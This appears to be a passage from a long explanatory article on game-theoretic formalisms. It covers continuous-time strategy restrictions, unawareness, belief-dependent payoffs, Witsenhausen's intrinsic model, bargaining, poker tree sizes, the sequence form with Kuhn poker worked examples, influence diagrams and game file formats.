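Stinchcombe later kept the grid but made its steps infinitesimal, instead of taking a limit. Every moment then has a next one, and strategies always lead to a unique result. But some of these results have no corresponding path in ordinary continuous time, such as when players in matching pennies randomise afresh at every step.

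### Restricting how players react

Rosu instead builds on a condition called inertia, which James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod introduced in 1993. Inertia requires a player, after any history, to hold one action for some positive length of time, whatever the others do. Rule A breaks this condition because it requires a player who has played 0 so far to switch immediately after any 1, however soon it comes.

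A delayed version of Rule A, "play 1 if you played 1 at least a second ago", satisfies inertia. The only play that fits it is 0 at every time. Any 1 would need another 1 at least a second earlier, which would need another before it, and so on back to the first second, when the player must play 0.

Inertia delays a player's response, and opponents can exploit the delay. Bergin and MacLeod therefore also allow strategies that are limits of strategies with shorter and shorter delays. Rosu uses this idea to model a market where traders can punish each other immediately. Because continuous time has no next instant, the model also stops the clock when a trader leaves the market, and the remaining traders play the next stage at the same instant.

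Kamada and Rao study games with random events in which players do nothing most of the time and act at separate moments. They impose two conditions on each player's strategy.

- **Traceability:** if the other players never act again, some play fits the strategy.
- **Frictionality:** in every play that fits the strategy, the player acts only finitely many times in any finite period.

If 0 means doing nothing, Rule B violates traceability and Rule A violates frictionality. When every player's strategy meets both conditions, exactly one play follows any history, with probability one. The proof works by finding the players' actions one at a time. This is possible even though continuous time has no next moment, because each player acts only finitely often and so there is always a next action.

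These conditions allow some strategies that inertia excludes. For example, a player might act at time 2t if the opponent first acted at time t. The delay t can be arbitrarily short, so the strategy has no inertia, but the player acts at most once. Conversely, a player who acts at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on satisfies inertia but not frictionality.

Kamada and Rao also allow more actions than Simon and Stinchcombe do. In one of their applications, several owners decide when to harvest a forest whose volume grows at random. In the best equilibrium, the number of times they cut trees in a year is always finite but has no upper limit. When events are random, expected payoffs exist only if the players' behaviour is measurable, which requires a further condition.

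A modeller could instead allow all strategies and assign a very low payoff whenever the result is undefined. Kamada and Rao examine this idea for behaviour that is not measurable. They show that under some conditions almost anything becomes an equilibrium, because players can threaten to answer a deviation with behaviour that has no defined expected payoff. Restricting strategies can therefore change which outcomes are equilibria.

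The main limitation of standard game trees in continuous time is that players cannot act continuously. Such trees cannot describe a driver who adjusts speed at every instant or a firm that changes its output smoothly.

### Putting the restrictions into the tree

Kern objects to all restrictions on strategies. A tree already determines which strategies exist, because a player may combine any available action at one node with any available action at another. If a modeller forbids some combinations, an equilibrium may survive only because a profitable deviation was forbidden. It is also unclear whether the restricted game still has a tree.

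Kern and Alós-Ferrer therefore put the restrictions into the rules of the game. At time 0, each player chooses an action and how long to hold it. When that time runs out, the player may change action. If anyone does, the others may react at once, and everybody then chooses a new holding time. Players see each other's actions but not the holding times, which need not affect payoffs.

The resulting tree is regular and up-discrete, so every combination of strategies gives exactly one outcome. Players can make the holding times as short as they like, and can even shrink them so that infinitely many changes occur before a certain time. They then continue from that time, as the two people did after infinitely many rounds of talk. For players who act now and then, this seems the cleanest solution, since it needs no restrictions on strategies. But players still cannot choose an action that rises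 smoothly with time.

Rapsch shows that some restriction of this kind is necessary. In games where an outcome is a path of actions over time, every combination of strategies determines a unique outcome if and only if time is essentially well-ordered. A set of times is well-ordered if every non-empty part of it has an earliest member. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … are well-ordered, and so are the times 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … followed by 1. The real numbers are not, because the times after noon have no earliest member.

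Rapsch therefore defines a looser kind of model for continuous time, the stochastic process form. Its action paths are limits of paths from games that do satisfy the requirement. To handle immediate reactions, he extends the time axis "vertically", so that events can have an order within a single instant. The model has its own versions of information sets, subgames and equilibrium, and covers games in which players adjust their actions continuously. It also addresses open problems in games of timing, such as Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1985 model of two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. However, a stochastic process form is not itself an extensive-form game, and the tree describes only the games that approach continuous time.

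### A laboratory test

The theory predicts that people should behave very differently in continuous and discrete time. Ordinary experiments cannot test this properly because people take time to notice and respond to what others do, which leaves some delay, or inertia, even when the computer updates continuously. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, developed laboratory methods that remove this delay. They used a simple timing game to compare play without delay to play in discrete time, then reintroduced delays of different lengths.

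The gap between discrete and continuous time was very large, as the theory suggests. With delays, behaviour in some settings returned roughly to its discrete-time level, as subgame perfect equilibrium predicts. But Calford and Oprea found that the length of the delay mattered, which the equilibrium does not predict. Behaviour was close to that in discrete time when delays were long, and approached that in continuous time as they shrank towards zero.

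Calford and Oprea attribute this to strategic uncertainty, or not knowing what the other player will do. The Prisoner's Dilemma above suggests why it might matter. Exact equilibrium predicts constant defection with either 10 or 1,000 steps, but a player who cooperates for one step while the other defects loses 0.1 with 10 steps and only 0.001 with 1,000. People who respond to the size of this risk will change their behaviour gradually as the delay shrinks. Simon and Stinchcombe's nearly exact equilibria allow for this, so they are probably a better guide to the experiment than exact equilibrium on a fine grid.

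## Which situations does the formalism fail to capture?

Drawing even a small finite tree means assuming that all the players know the whole tree, that payoffs depend only on what happens, that moves come in an order, and that every message or agreement is a move. For situations that break these assumptions, game theorists have either drawn a larger tree or changed the definition of a game.

### Actions that a player has never thought of

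Harsanyi's opening move by nature handles players who are unsure of each other's payoffs, but those players must still know every possibility. Suppose a farmer can sell a field or lease it to a neighbour, who can graze the land or drill a well there. The farm story is added here to illustrate an abstract game analysed in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007).

```
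Farmer
 |-- sell .................... (1, 1)
 |-- lease --> Neighbour
                |-- graze .... (0, 2)
                |-- drill .... (2, 3)
```

If both know about drilling, the farmer leases and the neighbour drills. A farmer who has never heard of drilling expects 0 from leasing, so sells. Leasing is the farmer's Nash equilibrium choice because the neighbour will drill, but a farmer unaware of drilling cannot reason that way.

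Halpern and Rêgo give each point of view its own tree. Suppose both people do know about drilling, but the farmer thinks there is a probability p that the neighbour has never thought of it. The actual game is the tree above, and there are also two subjective trees.

```
The farmer's tree
Nature
 |-- neighbour aware (1 - p) --> Farmer*
 |                                |-- sell .................. (1, 1)
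 |                                |-- lease --> Neighbour
 |                                               |-- graze .. (0, 2)
 |                                               |-- drill .. (2, 3)
 |-- neighbour unaware (p) ----> Farmer*
                                  |-- sell .................. (1, 1)
                                  |-- lease --> Neighbour

|-- graze .. (0, 2)

The tree of an unaware neighbour
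Farmer
 |-- sell .................... (1, 1)
 |-- lease --> Neighbour
                |-- graze .... (0, 2)

* These two nodes form one information set.
```

The model also links each decision node to the tree that the player moving there believes in, and to an information set in that tree. The farmer's node in the actual game links to the farmer's tree. The unaware neighbour's node links to the smallest tree, where the farmer doesn't know about drilling either.

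Players can't plan for discovering an action they have never thought of, so each player has a separate strategy for each tree they might believe in. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best reply within its own tree. Leasing is worth 2(1 − p) to the farmer, who therefore leases if p is below 1/2. If p is above 1/2, the farmer sells and nobody drills, even though both know about drilling.

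Yossi Feinberg's 2004 and 2005 reports described situations where players may be unaware of parts of the game by listing what each player is aware of, what each is aware that the others are aware of, and so on. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, object that under Feinberg's approach even a standard game needs infinitely many copies of its tree. They avoid this by letting a player's information set lie in a different tree from the node where the player actually is.

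Halpern and Rêgo proved that, for finding equilibria, one standard tree can replace the whole collection of trees used to model unawareness. In this tree, nature first picks one of the original trees, each with a positive probability. Every combination of a player and a tree that the player might believe in becomes a separate player, which makes four players in the farm example. Each of them receives payoffs only if nature picked the tree they believe in, so nature's probabilities just rescale the payoffs. The Nash equilibria of this game match the generalised equilibria one for one.

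The formalism fails when players have to make sense of a surprise. In an example by Heifetz and colleagues, an adviser knows whether the state of the world is 0 or 1 and recommends policy 0 or policy 1. The adviser and the decision-maker each lose 1 if the policy doesn't match the state, and the adviser loses another 10 for a false recommendation. The decision-maker expects state 0 but hears a recommendation for policy 1.

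- A decision-maker who knew about state 1 but gave it probability zero can still explain the advice. No sensible adviser would pay 10 to lie, so the state must be 1, and policy 1 is best.
- A decision-maker who has never conceived of state 1 can only conclude that the adviser acted irrationally, and chooses policy 0.
- A decision-maker might also invent a wrong explanation, such as a state in which the adviser's interests are opposed to their own, and again choose policy 0.

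Deleting the unknown action from the tree doesn't work either. Suppose Players 1 and 2 get payoffs of 3 and 1 if they both go to a Bach concert, 1 and 3 if they both go to a Stravinsky concert, and nothing if they go to different concerts. Player 2 would always prefer a Mozart concert in another town, which would give them 2 and 6 if both went, but can get there only in Player 1's car. If Player 1 refuses to lend it, Player 2 can infer that Player 1 hopes for more than 2, which only Bach offers, so both go to Bach. Now suppose the Mozart concert is in their own town, but Player 2 hasn't heard of it and Player 1 doesn't mention it. Player 2 again has only two concerts to choose from, but can't infer anything from Player 1's silence without knowing there was something to mention, so they could both end up at either concert.

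Heifetz and colleagues therefore don't use equilibrium. Every increase in awareness is a surprise, and they doubt that the players would have a convention ready for it. Their analysis, which does need a new formalism, instead assumes that players look for the explanation that makes the others' past moves as rational as possible.

People may also suspect that they are missing something. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual move", an unspecified action followed by the player's guess at the payoffs. In such a model, a government that fears an unknown enemy weapon might seek peace. They compare the guess to the score a chess program gives a position when it stops searching.

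### Payoffs that depend on expectations

Ann can keep 1 dollar or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, giving each of them 2 dollars, or grab, giving himself 4 and Ann nothing. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, suppose that Bob feels guilty about letting Ann down. Let α be the probability Ann assigned to Bob sharing, and let β be Bob's estimate of α once she has trusted him. Grabbing is then worth 4 − 5β to Bob.

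| Bob's estimate β | Bob's payoff from sharing | Bob's payoff from grabbing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2/5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |

The last column always refers to the same terminal node, "trust, grab". If Bob's payoff at that node were a fixed number above 2, he would grab regardless of what Ann expected, and if it were below 2, he would always share.

Harsanyi's types do not help here, although they also contain beliefs about beliefs. A type's beliefs are about facts settled before play, such as a firm's costs, so the modeller can calculate every payoff before solving the game. But Ann's expectation is about Bob's choice, which only the solution determines.

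Fixed payoffs cannot fully capture a player's wish to surprise someone. In *Language-based Games* (2013), Bob wants to propose marriage to Alice when she doesn't expect it. His payoff from proposing falls, and his payoff from not proposing rises, with the probability α that Alice gives to a proposal. Suppose these payoffs are 1 − α and α. If α is below 1/2, Bob will certainly propose, so Alice should have expected it. If α is above 1/2, he certainly won't, so she should not have. Only α = 1/2 is consistent, and Bob must then propose half the time. No fixed payoffs could make this the only equilibrium. Only Bob chooses, and one of his two options would always be at least as good as the other, so choosing it with certainty would be an equilibrium.

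John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced these "psychological games" in 1989. They replaced the payoff uᵢ(z) with uᵢ(z, μᵢ), where μᵢ contains player i's beliefs about the others' strategies, about their beliefs, and so on. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), a paper on verifying such games, defines an equilibrium as a pair of strategies and beliefs in which the beliefs match the strategies and no player can gain by changing strategy while the beliefs stay fixed.

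This can produce many equilibria. Suppose a taxi passenger with wealth w tips m, thinks the driver expects μ, and has the payoff

w − m − 2·max(μ − m, 0).

For each dollar below μ, the passenger saves 1 but loses 2 to guilt, so the passenger tips exactly μ. Any affordable tip is therefore an equilibrium if both people expect it.

The 1989 framework allows payoffs to depend only on what players believe before the game starts. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show why this is too restrictive. Ann would trust Bob only if she thought the probability that he would share, α, was at least 1/2. Otherwise she would keep her dollar. After she trusts him, Bob can infer that α is at least 1/2, so grabbing is worth at most 1.5 to him and he shares. Ann can foresee this and trust him. The argument requires Bob's payoff to depend on β, his estimate of α, after Ann's move, which the 1989 framework doesn't allow.

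Payoffs can also depend on other people's beliefs and on plans. An unemployed woman may care whether her neighbour ends up thinking she is hard-working. If Ann could throw away her winnings and planned to, she never expected to receive anything, so Bob couldn't let her down by grabbing. The play "trust, grab" is the same whether or not she had this plan.

*Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) proves that every psychological game has an equivalent in another framework, where payoffs depend on states that can encode the players' beliefs. That framework extends Harsanyi's, so the theorem does not turn psychological games into ordinary trees. The nodes and information sets can stay the same, but the payoff functions are new mathematical objects. They also make the theory more complex. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, acknowledge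 that it involves infinite hierarchies of beliefs.

### Decisions without a fixed order

A tree fixes the order of moves first and then adds information. In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen introduced the intrinsic model, which starts with information instead and describes only what each decision may depend on. The model has a set of states of nature and a set of agents, each of whom makes one decision from their own set of actions. A configuration combines one state of nature with one action for every agent. In the finite case, each agent's information is a partition of the configurations, and the agent must take the same action at every configuration in a cell.

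Heymann and colleagues turned this into what they call a game in product form by assigning the agents to players and adding preferences. Kuhn's poker needs three agents, one for Player 2 and one for each of Player 1's turns. Each agent either puts a unit into the pot or doesn't, so with six deals there are 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations. Player 2's agent distinguishes six cells, one for each combination of Player 2's card and Player 1's first action. Player 1's second agent has an action in every configuration, even if the hand is already over, in which case the action doesn't affect the payoffs.

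The order of moves follows from what each player knows. If Alice knows Bob's action when she chooses, and Bob knows nothing about hers, then Bob must move first. If neither knows what the other does, the modeller doesn't need to invent an order.

Since the model has no paths to follow, the agents' plans may not determine a result. Suppose Alice and Bob each knew the other's action. If Alice copies Bob and Bob does the opposite of Alice, no configuration fits both plans, and if each copies the other, two configurations fit. Heymann and colleagues call a model playable if every combination of strategies fits exactly one configuration in each state of nature.

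Witsenhausen found a playable model that no tree can represent, and Heymann and colleagues illustrate it with a story. Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a circular table with their eyes closed. Each reaches left with their left hand or right with their right hand. If two hands meet, the third person hears a clap. Each person's choice may depend on whether they hear one.

Suppose all three plan to reach right unless they hear a clap. If everyone reaches right, no hands meet and everyone has followed the plan. If everyone reached left, nobody would hear a clap, so they should have reached right. If they reached in different directions, exactly two hands would meet. The person who heard the clap would then reach left and the other two would reach right, but two people who both reach right cannot touch hands. Everyone reaching right is therefore the only result that fits these plans, and every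 other combination of plans also has exactly one result that fits. Yet the game cannot start, because each person would have to wait for the other two to reach first.

Witsenhausen's causality condition excludes such cases by requiring an order of agents, possibly different in different configurations, in which each agent's information depends only on nature and on earlier agents. A finite model that meets this condition can be drawn as a tree by letting the agents move in that order. The intrinsic model therefore goes beyond trees mainly by including games like the clapping one, which people could not play. For other finite games, it is better seen as a different way to write down a tree.

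Carrying results over from trees to the product form still takes work. Kuhn's theorem depends on what a player knew and did earlier, and a product form has no built-in order in time. Heymann and colleagues say that a player has perfect recall if her agents can be ordered so that each one knows everything the earlier ones knew and did. The order may vary between configurations. They prove that in a playable model it can be read as an order in time, because no agent's information depends on what the player's later agents do.

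As with Aumann's roulette wheel, the randomness comes from numbers drawn before play, here one for each agent. Under a mixed strategy a player's agents share their numbers, while under a behaviour strategy each agent uses only its own. The proof fixes the other players' strategies and nature's probabilities.

1. For each agent, calculate the joint probabilities of that agent's action and the earlier agents' actions under the mixed strategy, given what the agent knows.
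2. Split these into the probability of the earlier actions and the probability of the agent's own action given the earlier ones. Because of perfect recall, the agent knows the earlier actions, so the second probability depends only on the agent's information. The agent can reproduce it with their own random number, which gives a candidate behaviour strategy.
3. Replace the mixed strategy with the candidate for one agent at a time, in order, and show that each replacement preserves the probabilities.
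4. After the last replacement, the behaviour strategy and the mixed strategy give the same probability distribution over configurations.

The probability in step 2 has the same role as the ratio wₖ/wₖ₋₁ in the proof for finite trees. Heymann and colleagues also show that perfect recall is necessary, as it is for trees. Unlike Aumann's version of the theorem, theirs does not require the order of a player's decisions to be fixed in advance, but it allows each player only finitely many decisions.

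### Promises, contracts and open-ended rules

Suppose that Bob, in the earlier example with Ann, feels no guilt and gets 1 if Ann keeps her dollar. He would grab, so Ann doesn't trust him, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if she trusted him and he shared. Bob would like to promise to share, so the tree needs a move that represents the promise.

If the promise is only words, it adds a branch but changes no payoffs, and Bob still grabs. If it is a contract with a fine of 3, grabbing gives him 1 and he shares. But somebody has to collect the fine. The modeller could add a court as a player, who then needs a reason to enforce the contract. Or nature could enforce it with probability q, which makes grabbing worth 4 − 3q, so that Bob shares only if q is above 2/3. (If Bob does feel guilt, words alone may be enough, because a promise that Ann believes raises her expectations and makes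 grabbing more painful.)

Nash applied the same approach to bargaining. Cooperative game theory leaves out the moves and uses axioms, such as efficiency and symmetry, to select an outcome from those the players could agree on. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) describes the research agenda Nash proposed in 1953 as a bridge between cooperative and non-cooperative approaches. One way to connect them is to find a game with explicit moves whose equilibrium gives the outcome the axioms select.

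Nash's axioms select an equal split when two people divide a dollar, value money equally and get nothing if they disagree. Rubinstein's game of alternating offers gives nearly the same split when delay reduces the payoffs only slightly, but other bargaining procedures do not.

| Procedure | First proposer's share |
|---|---|
| Nash's axioms, no procedure | 50 cents |
| Alternating offers, δ = 0.99 | 50.25 cents |
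| Alternating offers, δ = 0.5 | 66.67 cents |
| One offer, accept or reject | 100 cents |

Under the axioms, all four rows are the same problem because they have the same possible divisions and the same result of disagreement. In a tree, the procedure can determine who gets the money.

The open-endedness of real negotiations is therefore a serious objection. Negotiators interrupt each other, call in third parties, return to points they had settled, and argue about the procedure itself. A modeller can add any of these as moves without changing the definition of a game, but nobody can list them all. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's comparison of complete rules to a perfect vacuum is a good defence of a tree that isolates the effect of one procedure, but a weaker defence of one meant to predict a particular negotiation, since the choice of rules can change the answer from 50 cents to a dollar.

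A negotiator may also break a deadlock by inventing a proposal that nobody had considered, and that was therefore missing from every player's tree. One of Halpern and Rêgo's virtual moves could stand for "some offer we haven't thought of yet", but its payoffs would only be the players' guesses.

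## How large do game trees get, and what shorter descriptions exist?

The rules of two-player limit Texas hold'em fit on a page, but the game tree they define has hundreds of quadrillions of nodes. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the players bet in four rounds. The limit version fixes the size of each bet and caps the number of bets per round. In the no-limit version, a player may bet almost any whole-dollar amount up to what they have left.

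*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives the exact sizes of these trees, leaving out points where a player has only one legal action. The blinds in the table are forced opening bets.

| Game | Nodes where a player decides | Information sets | Terminal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn's poker | 24 | 12 | 30 |
| Limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ |
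| No-limit, blinds of $1 and $2, $400 each | 1.4 × 10⁵¹ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁵¹ |
| No-limit, blinds of $50 and $100, $20,000 each | 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶⁵ |

Counting the information sets in limit hold'em takes one multiplication per round. In the last round, a player can see 56,189,515,200 combinations of private and shared cards, and there are 5,670 possible decision points in the betting, which gives about 319 trillion information sets. Each contains 990 nodes, one for every pair of cards the opponent may hold.

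The two no-limit games have the same ratio of money to blinds. The second tree is larger only because its players can divide their money more finely. Much of a tree's size can therefore come from the modeller's choice of unit. Johanson doubts that a player with $20,000 gains much from distinguishing a bet of $99 from one of $101.

Storing one byte for each action at each information set of limit hold'em would take 33 terabytes, even after merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits. For the largest game, Johanson calculated that a standard solution method would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes of memory. A yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nash's theorem still guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, because it requires only that the tree be finite.

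### Why the payoff table is worse

The strategic form is usually far larger than the tree. *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, a set of slides by von Stengel, gives an example in which Player 1 sees one of ℓ possible moves and answers left or right. The tree has 3ℓ + 1 nodes, but Player 1 has ℓ information sets and therefore 2^ℓ pure strategies. With ℓ = 100, that is 301 nodes and about 10³⁰ strategies. Merging strategies that differ only at information sets ruled out by the player's own earlier moves doesn't reduce this number, because Player 1 moves only once per play.

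In limit hold'em, each player has half of the information sets and at least two actions at each, so each player's number of pure strategies has more than 48 trillion digits.

Researchers long thought the strategic form had too many pure strategies to be useful for computation. Farina calls that belief unfounded because a computer can exactly reproduce a learning method that keeps a weight on every pure strategy, and it can do so without listing them.

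### The sequence form

A player's strategy can be described without giving a probability for every complete plan. The Soviet mathematician I. V. Romanovskii published a shorter description in 1962, but English-speaking researchers long overlooked it. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo developed similar ideas in 1992. In *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, von Stengel (1996) proposed the sequence form, which replaces pure strategies with sequences of one player's own choices.

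In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 sequences: the empty sequence ∅ and, for each of the three cards, check, bet, check then fold, and check then call. Player 2 also has 13: the empty sequence and, for each card, checking or betting after a check and folding or calling after a bet. By comparison, each player has 64 pure strategies.

**Each sequence gets a weight**, which is the product of the probabilities of the player's own actions in it. Let x(Qkc) be Player 1's weight for checking the Queen and then calling, and let y(Jkb) be Player 2's weight for betting the Jack after Player 1 checks. If Player 1 always checks the Queen and then calls a bet two times in three, x(Qk) = 1, x(Qkc) = 2/3 and x(Qkf) = 1/3.

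**Write the constraints.** The weights cannot be negative, and the empty sequence has weight 1. At each information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from it must add up to the weight of the sequence that leads to it. For the Queen, this means

x(Qk) + x(Qb) = 1

x(Qkf) + x(Qkc) = x(Qk).

The same two equations hold for the Jack and the King, so Player 1 has seven in all. Any weights that satisfy them describe a strategy. The probability of calling with the Queen is x(Qkc)/x(Qk), as in the proof of Kuhn's theorem.

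**Add up the terminal nodes.** Player 1's expected payoff is

Σ u₁(z) · π(z) · x(z) · y(z),

where the sum runs over the thirty terminal nodes z, π(z) is the probability of the deal, and x(z) and y(z) are the weights of the players' sequences on the way to z. Suppose Player 2 folds the Jack to a bet and bluffs with it one time in three after a check. The deal QJ then contributes the following.

| Terminal node | u₁ | π | x | y | Product |
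|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QJkk | +1 | 1/6 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| QJkbf | −1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/54 |
| QJkbc | +2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/27 |
| QJbf | +1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| QJbc | +2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These add up to 1/6.

The table of payoffs for pairs of sequences has 13 × 13 = 169 cells, of which only 30 contain a payoff. The strategic form has 4,096 cells. Unlike the payoff under behaviour strategies, the expected payoff here is a sum that is linear in Player 1's weights when the other player's weights are fixed, because each product in it contains only one of Player 1's weights. Yorulmaz and Başar state the same property for any number of players.

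Perfect recall matters in the constraints, because it gives each equation one definite weight on its right-hand side. If Player 1 forgot the card after checking, the set where Player 1 faces a bet would follow three sequences: checking the Jack, the Queen or the King. The probability of calling would have to be the same after each, which requires

x(Jkc)/x(Jk) = x(Qkc)/x(Qk) = x(Kkc)/x(Kk),

and these equations are not linear.

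### Solving a game by linear programming

A linear programme maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and computers solve such problems quickly. If Player 2's weights are fixed, finding Player 1's best reply is a linear programme. We can find Player 2's best strategy by working with upper bounds on what Player 1 could earn.

Let v₂(Q) be an upper bound on Player 1's payoff from facing a bet with the Queen, and let v₁(Q) be one for the whole game with the Queen. Both count payoffs multiplied by the probability of the deal. Each bound must be at least as high as the result of every available action:

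- fold: v₂(Q) ≥ −(1/6)[y(Jkb) + y(Kkb)]
- call: v₂(Q) ≥ (1/6)[2y(Jkb) − 2y(Kkb)]
- check: v₁(Q) ≥ (1/6)[y(Jkk) − y(Kkk)] + v₂(Q)
- bet: v₁(Q) ≥ (1/6)[y(Jbf) + 2y(Jbc) + y(Kbf) − 2y(Kbc)]

The Jack and the King each have four similar inequalities. Player 2 then chooses the weights y and the six bounds together to make v₁(J) + v₁(Q) + v₁(K) as small as possible. This programme has 18 unknowns, 12 inequalities and 6 equations, not counting the condition that the weights are non-negative. At the minimum, v₁ is −1/3 for the Jack, −1/9 for the Queen and 7/18 for the King, which add up to −1/18, the value Kuhn found.

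The method works for any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, and the programme's size grows only in proportion to the tree. If the payoffs don't sum to zero, the sequence form gives a linear complementarity problem instead, which is also proportional in size to the tree. Carlton Lemke's algorithm then finds one equilibrium. *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, by von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, reports computational experiments in which only the sequence form was tractable for larger games.

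The sequence form cannot help much when the tree is too large. For limit hold'em, researchers needed an iterative method that improves a strategy through repeated self-play and stores its numbers in compressed form. In 2015, they reported running it on 200 computers for 68.5 days, using 11 terabytes of disk. On average, no opponent can win more than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from the resulting strategy.

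### Merging histories into states

Johanson could not count the no-limit games by walking through their trees, so he grouped betting histories that continue in the same way. Within a betting round, a player's options depend only on how much money they have left, the bet they face and whether they may check. The algorithm keeps one running total of the histories that reach each combination of these facts, and adds it to the totals for the combinations that can follow. The largest game needed about 400 million totals and took nearly two days.

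Stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, use this idea to describe a game as a set of states. In each state the players choose actions, and the state and actions determine the players' immediate payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors until one of them has three more wins than the other. Five states are enough, one for each value of one player's lead from −2 to 2. In each state, three of the nine combinations of hands raise the lead, three lower it and three leave it unchanged. The game tree is infinite, and about 1.7 billion histories are still unfinished after ten rounds.

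A state-based description assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. In chess, the board alone isn't a state, because the right to castle depends on whether the king has moved. The standard version also assumes that every player sees the state. In poker, two betting histories may put the same amount of money in the pot but give different evidence about the opponent's cards, so a player can't treat them alike. Factored-observation stochastic games handle hidden cards by giving each player observations instead of the state.

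Merging histories makes strategies easier to choose only if players ignore how they reached the current state. Shapley proved that neither player loses anything by doing so in a two-player zero-sum game where every round has some chance of being the last. In other games, ignoring the history can remove equilibria. The two firms that compete every month, for example, are always in the same state. If their plans depend only on the state, neither can punish the other for producing too much, and cooperation becomes impossible.

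### Recording what depends on what

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) describes a game by its variables instead of its histories. The diagram has ovals for chance variables, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for payoffs, connected by arrows that never form a loop. Arrows into a chance variable or a payoff show what it depends on, and arrows into a decision show what the player knows when making it.

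In one example, builders extend a road from north to south past plots of land on both sides. When the road reaches a plot, its owner decides what to build, knowing how suitable the land is and what stands immediately to the north on both sides of the road. The owner's payoff depends on the land's suitability, the new building, and the buildings to the north, to the south and across the road.

With 20 owners and two possible values for each variable, the tree has 4²⁰ terminal nodes, about 1.1 trillion, each with 20 payoffs. The diagram has 60 nodes and needs at most 32 payoffs for each owner, 640 in all. The payoff of an owner in the middle of the road depends on five of the 40 variables, so the tree repeats each of those 32 numbers once for every combination of the other 35, about 34 billion times. Yet the tree has at most 160 information sets, since each owner can face at most eight situations.

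A diagram can also show which decisions can be solved separately. In another of Koller and Milch's examples, Alice may poison a tree that blocks her view. Her neighbour Bob sees whether the tree is sick, but not why, and may call a tree doctor. The chance that a sick tree survives doesn't depend on the cause, so Bob can choose his best reply without estimating how likely Alice was to poison it. Alice, however, needs to predict Bob's choice. One can therefore solve Bob's decision before Alice's, although no subgame starts at Bob's information set because it contains both the poisoned and the unpoisoned case.

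These savings require each payoff and probability to depend on only a few variables. Diagrams also suit games in which every decision arises in every play, unlike Kuhn's poker, where Player 1 gets a second turn only after a check and a bet. Koller and Milch warn that for very uneven trees, a naive diagram can be exponentially larger than the tree. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, give a conversion that never produces a diagram larger than the tree, but they concede that trees are sometimes better for such problems.

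### When the available actions are random

In backgammon, the dice determine which moves a player may make. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) models such situations with an ordinary base game and, for each information set, a probability distribution over the sets of actions that may be available there. Any such game can be expanded into a standard tree by adding a chance move before each decision, but the tree may be huge. If an information set has ten actions and any of them can be missing, there are 1,023 possible non-empty sets of available actions.

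In their running example, a defender secretly picks heads or tails and an attacker picks twice. The attacker wins 1 if neither pick matches the defender's and loses 1 otherwise. With all actions available, each side is equally likely to choose heads or tails, the attacker repeats the first pick, and the game is worth 0. In a variant, tails is unavailable at the attacker's second turn half the time. If the attacker finds out only on reaching that turn, starting with tails is risky. The defender then picks heads two times in three, the attacker starts with heads one time in three, and the attacker loses 1/3 on average. If the attacker knows in advance, they can pick heads twice when tails will be missing and tails twice otherwise, which brings the average back to 0.

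Schwarz and colleagues assume that the sets of available actions at different information sets are independent of each other and don't affect payoffs. A player can then ignore which actions were available earlier, and a list with one weight for each sequence of the base game is enough to come as close as desired to an equilibrium. To choose an action, the player rescales the weights of the available actions to add up to 1. Without independence, a short description may not exist even for games in which players choose only once.

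### How software writes games down

Gambit, a free program for analysing games, stores a tree in a text file with one line for each node. This is the entry game from earlier:

```
EFG 2 R "Entry" { "Entrant" "Incumbent" }
p "" 1 1 "" { "stay out" "enter" } 0
t "" 1 "" { 0, 2 }
p "" 2 1 "" { "fight" "accommodate" } 0
t "" 2 "" { -1, -1 }
t "" 3 "" { 1, 1 }
```

A line that starts with p describes a player's node, and the two numbers after the empty name give the player and the information set. Lines that start with c describe chance nodes and include probabilities, and lines that start with t describe terminal nodes. The file doesn't list the edges, because the whole subtree under one branch comes before the next branch. Kuhn's poker takes 55 such lines and a header.

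OpenSpiel, a library that DeepMind researchers released in 2019, represents a game as a program. For any node, its functions return whose turn it is, the legal actions, the probabilities if it is a chance node, and the payoffs if the game is over. Another function applies an action to reach the next node, and another returns a label for what a player knows. Two nodes with the same label belong to the same information set. An algorithm can use these functions to explore part of hold'em without storing the rest of the tree.

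Errors are easier to find in a Gambit file because a program can check that all nodes in an information set have the same actions. If OpenSpiel code gives the same label to two nodes with different legal actions, the mistake may go unnoticed until play has reached both.
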